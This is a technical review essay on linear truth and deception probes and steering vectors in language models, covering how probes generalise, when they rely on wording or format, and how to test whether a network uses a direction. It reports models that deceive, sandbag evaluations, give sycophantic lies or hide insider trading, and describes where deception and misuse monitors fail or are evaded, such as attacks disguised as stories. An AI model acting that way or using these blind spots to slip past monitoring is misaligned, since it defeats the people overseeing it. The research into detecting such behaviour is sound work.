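*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested truth probes for LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta, on negated statements. The probes followed a design by Azaria and Mitchell and were small four-layer neural networks, not linear probes. The training statements covered subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements.

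At the model's fourth-to-last layer, the probe correctly classified 82% of statements about scientific facts, although its training data included none. On negated versions of these statements, its accuracy was 37%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 57%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in simple statements but not in negated ones.

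In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found the same reversal in some layers of a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They subtracted the mean activation and trained logistic probes on 1,116 statements about cities, with a weight decay of 0.1 (equivalent to λ = 0.1 and C ≈ 0.009 if the decay acts as an ordinary L2 penalty). From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes ranked new statements of the same kind almost perfectly, but they ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time (AUROC close to 0). In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements also ranked the negated ones well.

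Poulis and colleagues measured two directions at each layer to explain the change. The general direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated. The reversing direction ranks true statements above false ones when they are ordinary and below them when they are negated, as a signal for familiar pairings would. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated.

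So a failure under negation at one layer doesn't show that the network lacks a general truth signal. But this can't fully explain the older result, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed three of the last nine layers, not early ones. The model may also matter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable models.

### How far does a truth direction carry?

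In the experiments by Poulis and colleagues, the best evidence for a shared truth signal comes from probes trained on arithmetic. At layer 25, a probe trained on single-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 across plain statements about cities, negated ones and ones joined by "and". The probe can't have learned which cities go with which countries, because its training data contained no city names. A signal for familiar pairings would also have failed on the negated statements, since negating a familiar pairing makes the statement false.

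Transfer was much worse for statements that take several steps to check. A probe trained on statements that count cities in a list of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. A probe trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. These harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues did not examine whether the model could judge them correctly. If it couldn't, any probe would have little truth signal to detect.

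The wording of the prompt also affected the probes. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just showing it the statement, the probe directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones. Asking the question also raised the arithmetic probe's average AUROC on the city statements to 1.0. A truth probe therefore needs testing on the kinds of prompts it will be used with.

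*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a report on an online forum, covers a wider range of tasks. Its author trained about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight methods, ten layers and 18 datasets, with 400 questions per probe. The author scored each probe by "recovered accuracy", which is its accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best one, a difference-in-means probe, averaged 93%.

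Those percentages make the probes look a little better than they are. If the best probe for a two-choice dataset is 90% accurate, a probe that recovers 80% of that is 72% accurate, and random guessing would recover 56%. In most cases the author also compared the probe's scores for competing answers to the same question, which tests how well the probe ranks answers, not whether a fixed threshold separates right answers from wrong ones.

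Linear discriminant analysis did better than the other methods on its training distribution but worse on new data. This is probably because it estimates a covariance matrix over thousands of coordinates from 400 examples and gives large weights to directions in which the activations hardly vary.

The probes might have read how likely a statement is to occur in text, rather than whether it is true. In a comment below the report, a researcher whose paper it replicates described a test on negated statements about cities. In Llama-2-70B, the truth and likelihood of these statements had a correlation of −0.63. Truth probes still often transferred to the negated statements, so likelihood can't be the full explanation.

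### From false statements to lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested whether a probe trained to judge the truth of statements could also detect when a model misleads someone. The tests included models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation (sandbagging). Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, describe the probe as a logistic regression trained on factual claims, with a penalty setting of α = 1 and each token's activation as an example. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, cite the 2025 study as showing that probes can reliably detect deceptive intent.

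Ying and colleagues looked for the limits of such transfer in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They averaged the activations over each response at layer 33 and trained a logistic probe on them with α = 10⁻⁴. If α is 1/C, where C is scikit-learn's parameter, the probe had almost no regularization. They chose these settings because they gave good transfer among five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical.

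Probes trained on any one of the five kinds transferred well to the other four and to some of the deception tests. This choice of settings may have inflated the results among the five kinds, but it doesn't explain the failures Ying and colleagues found elsewhere. On two new kinds of lie, both their own probes and earlier designs had an AUROC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

The first was sycophantic lying. The model answered a science question, then saw it again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. If the model switched, Ying and colleagues counted its new answer as a lie, although the expert may have persuaded it. They got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, or with high confidence, which makes persuasion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

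A probe trained on these sycophantic lies had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the same kind. But the user disagreed with the model's original answer in every lie and agreed with it in every honest example, so the probe could have been detecting that disagreement instead of dishonesty.

In the other test, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the user's expectation and counted as the lie. A probe that tracked literal truth should have scored near 0, and one that tracked the expected answer should have scored near 1. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes tracked neither consistently.

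A single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that a general truth direction exists. However, the probe had training examples from every domain, so its direction could be a combination of domain-specific ones, as they accept. Training on all but one domain and testing on the one left out would be a better check.

They also found that transfer between two domains depends almost entirely on a weighted cosine similarity between the domains' probes (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). This weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' logits on the test data, which explains why two directions can look almost perpendicular and still classify alike. Calculating it requires a probe trained on the new domain, so researchers can't use it to predict transfer until they have labelled examples there.

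The penalty affected one of their conclusions. In the Llama models, probes transferred better between sycophancy and other kinds of truth before chat training than after it. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the same loss of alignment with a penalty of α = 1, but not with α = 10⁻⁴.

Probes can also fail when models role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who believe falsehoods, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers came with the same persona prompt. If the prompts differ, a probe can do well by detecting the persona.

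Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, studied three open models and found that some reliably misled people without stating anything false.

### From role-play to insider trading

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether a probe that transfers badly has too little information or just the wrong direction. They trained logistic probes with λ = 10 on layer 15 activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from role-play scenarios, then tested them on other datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They standardised all activations using the training set's mean and standard deviation.

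The probe had an AUROC of 0.87 when the model was asked whether it had traded on inside information, 0.71 on its written reports of the trades, and 0.61 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each target reached at least 0.87, even when Yoo and Skapars restricted them to the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. The information was therefore present in directions that the original probe could have used.

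They then used labels from the target data to search for a few of those directions that would make the role-play probe transfer. Sets of 8 to 15 directions raised its AUROC to 0.93 on the trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. This shows that such sets exist, but a researcher facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have the labels used to find them.

In a more realistic version, a language model read the examples at both ends of each direction and judged whether the contrast would generalise. Keeping only the 19 directions it rated highest raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on the trading reports, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. This amounts to a prior with zero variance along the other directions. An ordinary L2 penalty can't select directions this way, because it favours strong directions whatever they encode. For example, the directions with the largest weights in the original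 probe transferred no better than the whole probe.

### Does the probe only read the text?

A deception probe might detect the prompt's instruction to deceive rather than the deception itself. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 conference paper, tests for this problem in probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Removing tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

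The removed tokens may be where the model represents its intentions most clearly, so this drop doesn't prove that the probes were only detecting words. The researchers therefore trained models to show the behaviours without mentioning them. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. This is stronger evidence that the probes relied on wording, although the extra training may also have changed how the models represent the behaviours.

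Probes that depend on wording can still transfer between datasets. *The Illusion of Intent* examines probes that detect malicious requests, which often score almost perfectly across datasets. Removing the most predictive words reduced their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, so the remaining words must have shifted the probes' scores in the wrong direction. A second test used harmless and malicious requests with the same vocabulary.

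A prompt's format can also correlate with a probe's labels. Researchers have used probes to argue that models recognise when they are being evaluated, but evaluations tend to have a distinctive layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varies the layout separately from whether the prompt is an evaluation, and finds that the probes mostly responded to the layout. The probes failed on free-form prompts, whatever style of language the prompts used.

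*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared lies that models tell when prompted with lies they have been trained to tell. Across 31 open models, two activation probes and two other detectors all detected prompted lies better in more capable models. Both probes did much worse on 13 models with trained-in lies. Cooney had verified from these models' written reasoning that they did not believe the lies. A detector that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, which Cooney attributes partly to choosing models with readable beliefs.

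Asking the model whether its own statements are truthful is a useful baseline for any of these probes. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported that this approach had an average AUROC of 0.82 on statements that included lies the models had been fine-tuned to tell. Its best method, which asked a model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88.

### Detecting cyberattacks in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect users who ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, using middle-layer activations from short prompts and conversations of several turns. They set the threshold on validation data, then tested the probes on data unlike either the training or the validation set. The long test prompts from ordinary traffic averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

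The table gives error rates at the fixed threshold. The last column is a weighted average over all nine test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

| Detector | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 6.2% |
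| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 2.0% |

The first linear probe missed only 14% of short attacks. It failed on long ones because it averaged its score over all the tokens. If 1,000 attack tokens score +10 and the other 899,000 score −2, the average is −1.99, so the probe misses the attack.

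The second linear probe uses the same weights but scores each prompt by the highest value of a moving average over its token scores. It catches 98% of the long attacks, so the direction still detects them. But with 900,000 tokens, a few harmless ones are likely to score highly by chance, and the probe flags far more ordinary prompts. An AUROC for whole prompts would not have separated the quality of the direction from the effect of how the token scores are combined.

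The attention probes are nonlinear and learn which tokens to count. The design with short windows did almost as well as one trained on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources to train. Kramár and colleagues also combined this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending Gemini only the uncertain 8% of cases. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

The work of Kramár and colleagues is the clearest success for probes in actual use, and Google has deployed misuse probes in Gemini that draw on it. The remaining weakness is deliberate evasion. When the researchers had a language model disguise attacks as stories, the probe with short windows missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

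### Language proficiency

Similar problems arise outside safety. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict how well language learners write. They used 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine collections, and activations from seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested five probe designs, both linear and nonlinear, and a baseline that used only essay length and average sentence and word length.

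Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan measured how well the probes' predictions agreed with the official levels using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large mistakes more than small ones. When the training and test essays came from the same collections, the probes averaged 0.587, 0.141 better than the baseline. When they held out a whole collection for testing, the average fell to 0.379, only 0.043 better than the baseline. Larger models and nonlinear probes had the same problem.

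The collections make it easy for probes to rely on shortcuts. For example, 775 of the 806 Italian essays are at the second or third level, so a probe can predict the level fairly well just by detecting that an essay is in Italian. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned such regularities of topic, language and task.

However, some of the drop may come from the labels. One collection takes each learner's level from the course they attended, and another derives it from pairwise comparisons by 37 judges. If these scales differ, even a perfect measure of proficiency would not match both. Kappa also falls if a probe ranks the essays correctly but places every one a level too high. Measuring how well the probe ranks essays within each held-out collection would help to separate a missing proficiency signal from a shift in the scale.

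### When is a good detector enough?

A company that wants to block cyberattacks doesn't need to know whether its probe reads malicious intent, because a probe that relies on vocabulary will still catch attackers who keep using that vocabulary. On this view, a detector only has to predict well on the data it will be used on, and the right test is a sample of that data with reliable labels.

This argument is good when the company can keep checking. If it labels 10,000 ordinary requests, it can estimate a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. It can repeat the check when its model or users change, and send doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate detector.

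Missed attacks are much harder to count, because nobody routinely reviews requests that raised no alarm. The company can review a random sample, but if one request in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 10,000 contains about one. So it has to test the probe on attacks it already knows about or writes itself, and these may contain words a real attacker would avoid. Good predictions are therefore the weakest evidence for trusting a probe when attackers adapt. In that case, it matters whether the probe reads something they can change without giving up the attack.

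The stronger claim, that a probe reads the concept itself, is also necessary when nobody can supply the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that people want truth probes for statements whose truth they don't know, but can train and test them only on statements they can label with confidence. A probe for "true and commonly believed", or for "true and easy to verify online", would pass every such test. Suppose a researcher then uses a probe on a new scientific claim that most experts wrongly reject. A probe that reads common belief would confidently classify the claim as false, while one that reads the network's representation of truth might be useful if the network represents the claim as true.

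Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. To claim that a model knowingly lied, an auditor needs evidence that the probe's signal reflects the model's own judgement of the statement, and a high AUROC on lies that someone else scripted doesn't provide it.

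## Is the direction that predicts the label the one the network uses?

The direction that predicts the label is usually not exactly the one the network uses. A probe's weights predict the label from the activations, and the best predictor often uses coordinates that carry no information about the label to subtract noise from those that do. The probe's direction can therefore be quite different from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Researchers can't tell from either direction whether the network's later layers use the concept, so they also need to intervene on the activations.

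### Weights that cancel noise

Brain-imaging researchers ran into this problem earlier, because they train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors. A sensor that doesn't pick up the signal can still get a large weight, so Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on the weights could cut in the wrong place.

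Their simplest example has two sensors, but it works just as well for two coordinates of an activation. Suppose the first coordinate holds a truth signal s, which is +1 or −1, plus an unrelated quantity d, such as the statement's length, with a standard deviation of 2. The second coordinate holds only the length:

x₁ = s + d  
x₂ = d

A probe that uses only the first coordinate is right 69% of the time. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves exactly s, so a probe with weights (1, −1) is always right. The second weight is as large in magnitude as the first, although the second coordinate alone carries no information about truth.

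The coordinate without the signal can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the class averages are at ±1.5 on the first coordinate and identical on the second, but the noise on the two coordinates is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first. By their figures, it is right about 99% of the time, compared with 93% for the first coordinate alone.

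Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the direction in which the signal moves the data a pattern. For a probe with weights w, the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(w·x)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of a is the average change in that coordinate when the logit rises by 1. In the truth-and-length example, the variances are 5 and 4 and the covariance is 4, so Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The pattern correctly shows that truth affects only the first coordinate. Weights and pattern are guaranteed to point the same way only if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

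Regularisation brings a classifier's weights closer to the true pattern, but they still differ. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors and compared each classifier's weights with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 for logistic regression without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. After conversion, it was at least 0.96 for all three. The improvement under L2 is expected because a stronger penalty turns the weights towards the difference in means, which is (1, 0) in the truth-and-length example. But even the penalised classifiers gave large weights to a region with no signal.

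The gap is also large in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights and the pattern for 150 of their L2-penalised probes, which predict whether an activation from a chain of thought will recover the correct answer. The median cosine similarity between the two was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the median angle between them was more than 70 degrees. The pattern was almost identical to the difference in means, with a median similarity of 0.99. It also changed less than the weights when they refitted the probes on different questions.

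Converting the weights to a pattern doesn't remove correlates. If familiar pairings coincide with truth in the training data, both change with the probe's logit, and the pattern includes both. Haufe and colleagues accept that data analysis can't show whether two signals occur together naturally or only because of the experiment's design.

### Adding a direction and erasing one

Even the right pattern may have no effect on the network's output. Walker, Humayun and colleagues point out in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) that two groups of inputs can be perfectly separable at one layer and identical at the next, for example if the next layer's weights are all zero. Researchers can test for an effect in two ways.

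A researcher can steer the model by adding the probe's direction to an activation. If she adds a truth direction to the activation of a false statement and the model then treats the statement as true, adding that direction is enough to change what the later layers compute and the model's output. The network may still not depend on that direction in ordinary use.

Alternatively, she can apply Harding's test of use by erasing the direction, so that activations no longer differ along it. If the model doesn't get worse at judging statements, it may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Each test can therefore miss what the other detects, and a direction that passes both is a much better candidate for one the network uses.

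### Which probe has the larger effect?

Marks and Tegmark used the first test to compare probes for truth in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They showed a model statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", followed by "This statement is:", and recorded the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. They then added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and calculated the normalised indirect effect:

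NIE = (D\* − D₀) / (D₁ − D₀)

D₀ is the average probability difference for false statements, D₁ is the average for true ones, and D\* is the average for false statements after the intervention. If the three values were −0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the NIE would be 0.7. An NIE of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones.

As Bajwa and Poesio (2026) summarise the results in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, logistic probes classified statements better than mass-mean probes in the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, and about equally well in the 13B and 70B versions. But the mass-mean directions had the larger effect on the model's answers. Kenneth Li and colleagues had found the same for inference-time intervention, a 2023 method that steers selected parts of a model towards truthful answers.

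We would expect this from Haufe and colleagues' argument, because adding the logistic direction also changes coordinates that the probe used only to cancel noise. However, part of the difference may come from how Marks and Tegmark scaled the directions. They chose each direction's length so that adding it to the average false statement's activation gave the same probe score as the average true statement's.

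In the truth-and-length example, the scaled mass-mean vector is (2, 0), which is the whole distance between the two averages. The scaled logistic vector is (1, −1), which moves the first coordinate half as far and also changes the length signal. In general, the logistic vector covers a fraction cos²θ of the distance between the averages, where θ is its angle to the difference in means. A cosine of 0.30 gives 9%.

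A small effect could therefore mean that the experimenter hardly moved the activation towards the other class. Covering the remaining distance would take about 11 times the logistic vector, and most of that change would be perpendicular to the difference in means. So the mass-mean direction is still better for steering, but its larger NIE isn't evidence that the network doesn't use the logistic direction.

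### Does the result hold for other behaviours?

Bajwa and Poesio repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, such as a dam that might fail. They fitted logistic probes with λ = 10 on standardised activations and used the same scaling as Marks and Tegmark. To measure the NIE, they steered the model while it processed a conversation without the behaviour, then asked it whether the behaviour was present.

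The earlier pattern held for deception and high stakes. On real conversations unlike the training data, the logistic probe detected high stakes slightly better than the mass-mean probe (AUROC 0.77 compared with 0.74). But at twice the normal steering strength, the mass-mean direction had a much larger effect (an NIE of 1.34, compared with 0.32 for the logistic direction).

The pattern was reversed for sycophancy. A mass-mean probe on the last token was the best detector on new data, with an AUROC of 0.88, while the best direction for steering came from a logistic probe that had learned which tokens to weight most. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that this happened because the sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their final word, so averaging over all the tokens diluted the signal in the other steering directions. They didn't steer with the last-token direction, which would have tested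 this explanation.

They also let the steered model write its own replies, and another language model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each reply showed the behaviour. In the high-stakes test on new data, the mass-mean direction with the large NIE raised the average rating only from 1.7 to 2.4. For sycophancy on new data, the mass-mean direction at normal strength raised the rating from about 1 to 9.4, although its NIE was −0.92. The replies also became much less coherent.

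A direction can therefore change how the model judges a conversation without changing how it behaves, or the reverse. Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and nobody checked the ratings against human judgements. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layers using mass-mean directions, which may have favoured those directions slightly. Still, a researcher who says that a network "uses" a direction should specify which output the direction affects.

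### How to erase a concept

Elazar and colleagues introduced a test called amnesic probing in 2021. As Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, the experimenter finds a concept's direction with a linear probe, removes that direction from the activations and measures how the model's performance changes. One round often leaves some of the concept behind, so the experimenter trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the process until no linear probe beats chance.

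The truth-and-length example shows how this can go wrong. Removing the probe's direction, (1, −1), changes each activation from (s + d, d) to (d + s/2, d + s/2). Some of the truth signal remains, so a new probe can still classify 60% of statements correctly. The signal has also spread to the second coordinate, which used to hold only the length. A second round removes the direction (1, 1), which erases what remains of both truth and length.

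Belrose and colleagues derived a more careful method in 2023, called LEACE. It makes the smallest average squared change to the activations that prevents every linear probe from predicting the label better than its overall frequency allows. For a true-or-false label, this means making the two class averages equal:

x′ = x − a (w·(x − μ))

Here μ is the average activation, w is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), and a is the pattern that Haufe and colleagues' formula gives for w. LEACE measures the concept with the filter w and subtracts it along the pattern a. In the example, it changes (s + d, d) to (d, d), which removes truth completely and leaves the length unchanged. LEACE has a closed-form solution, so it doesn't need repeated rounds.

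### When erasure misleads

Suppose the network uses length, but not truth, to predict the next word. After two rounds of amnesic probing in the example, its predictions get worse, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it was using truth. This mistake is more likely if the probe relies partly on features correlated with the concept, as Kumar and colleagues proved probes often do, because erasing the probe's direction then also removes part of each of those features.

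A defender of erasure can reply that controls will detect much of this damage. The researcher can remove the same number of random directions and check that performance falls less. This control is weak unless she also matches the size of the change, because activations may vary far more along a probe's direction than along a random one. She can also test whether length and other properties are still decodable after the erasure. If the erasure removed only truth, the model should get worse at judging statements but not at unrelated tasks such as completing a rhyme.

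LEACE avoids the damage in the example, but it can't separate truth from familiarity if the two coincide in her data. The class averages then differ along both signals and LEACE removes both differences, so she needs her balanced set of statements here too.

Unchanged performance can also mislead her. LEACE blocks only linear probes, but the later layers of a network are nonlinear. For example, if half of the true statements are at +3 along some direction, the other half are at −3 and the false ones are at 0, the class averages are already equal and LEACE changes nothing, yet two neurons in the next layer could still tell the classes apart. The model might also retrieve the truth signal from an earlier token, so erasing it at one layer and position may not be enough.

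### When steering misleads

Adding a direction to a network's activations can affect the network through a route it doesn't normally use. Suppose a later neuron outputs max(0, z − 5), where z is a coordinate that never exceeds 3 on ordinary text. The neuron outputs zero on all such text, but if an experimenter adds 4 to z, the neuron can become active and change the model's answer.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) cites evidence that steering along a direction may change a network's behaviour even if the network doesn't ordinarily use that direction. One experiment found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all caused the same behaviour, and it's hard to believe that a network ordinarily uses that many. Another found that steering can work through "dormant pathways" unconnected to where the information seems to be encoded.

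The best reply is to keep the intervention close to what happens naturally. Marks and Tegmark's scaling does this for the mass-mean direction, because it moves the average false statement exactly to the average true one. A stricter version changes one statement's truth signal to the value it has for another:

x′ = x + a (w·x₂ − w·x)

The new activation has a truth score that occurs in real data. The rest of the activation stays the same, although the combination may still be unusual. The researcher should also check that random vectors of the same length have no effect, and that erasing the direction has one.

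Mehrafarin and Konstas's steering results show how a decodable signal can differ from a useful one. For each question, they separately averaged the activations that recovered the answer and those that didn't, then built a steering direction from the two averages. Turning Llama's activation to that question's direction raised its accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they instead used the average of the directions over a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

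The likely explanation is that each question's direction contained its answer, or steps towards it. The researchers had selected the recovering activations because these led to the correct answer, so the 85% is less surprising than it looks. The probes could detect something the recovering activations had in common, but that shared part didn't produce the answers.

### Why steering works for some behaviours and not others

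*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied steering vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and matching answers that didn't. Such vectors work on average for many behaviours, but have little effect on some examples and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

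Steering vectors were more reliable when the activation differences within individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the training activations of the two classes were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis about separation.

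Agreement between pairs can also be used to check a truth probe. Suppose there are minimal pairs from 25 topics. If the network has one shared truth feature, every pair's difference points along it and has a cosine similarity of 1 with the average difference. If the network has a separate signal for each topic, and these signals are perpendicular and equally strong, the similarity is only 0.2. A probe could score 100% in both cases. Low agreement would suggest that the probe, or the averaging, had combined separate signals into a general truth direction that the network doesn't have.

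High agreement doesn't prove that the network uses the direction, and more than one vector can work. Braun also made steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

### Tracing a probe's score through the network

A newer approach is to study how the network produces the probe's score. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of a language model with an approximation made of sparse features, only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they traced which features raised the probe's score and, separately, which raised the probability of the model's next token. They also removed groups of features to see what depended on them. The table gives results for two probes on Gemma-2-2B.

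| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those that affect only the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those that affect only the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those that affect both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the model represents a concept and chooses its next token through largely separate mechanisms. That is plausible for toxicity, where removing the probe's own features cut the score by 60% without changing any tokens. However, they had sorted the features by what each one affected, so some separation was bound to appear. They also checked only the most likely next token, and a model could use a toxicity signal several words later.

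The truth score was more closely tied to the output. Almost all of it depended on features that also affected the next token, and removing them changed that token for 67% of prompts. This is some evidence that the truth direction relies on computations the model uses, but those features may also have had other functions. The separation was also less consistent than the table suggests. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features that affected only the probe left the truth score almost unchanged.

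The structure of these traces also predicted a probe's accuracy at each layer. Predicted and actual accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer. At the layers where probes worked best, a few features had most of the influence on the score. The contrast was weaker for truth, which suggests that the network's computation of truth is more spread out.

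Without intervening on the model, Wang and colleagues measured how sensitive its next-token loss was to small changes in its activations, and what share of that sensitivity lay along a probe's directions. They compared this share with the one expected for random directions, then subtracted the result of the same comparison for a probe trained on random labels. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, the difference was positive in 90% of their measurements from training step 64 onwards, across 12 concepts such as parts of speech and types of named entity.

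The directions that these probes found mattered more than average to the model's predictions. But the model's sensitivity to them often diverged from the probes' accuracy later in training. For parts of speech, sensitivity peaked early and then fell, while the concept remained easy to decode. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how much the model's current predictions depend on the concept. Sensitivity is also measured using tiny changes, so it can't show what would happen if the concept were removed entirely.
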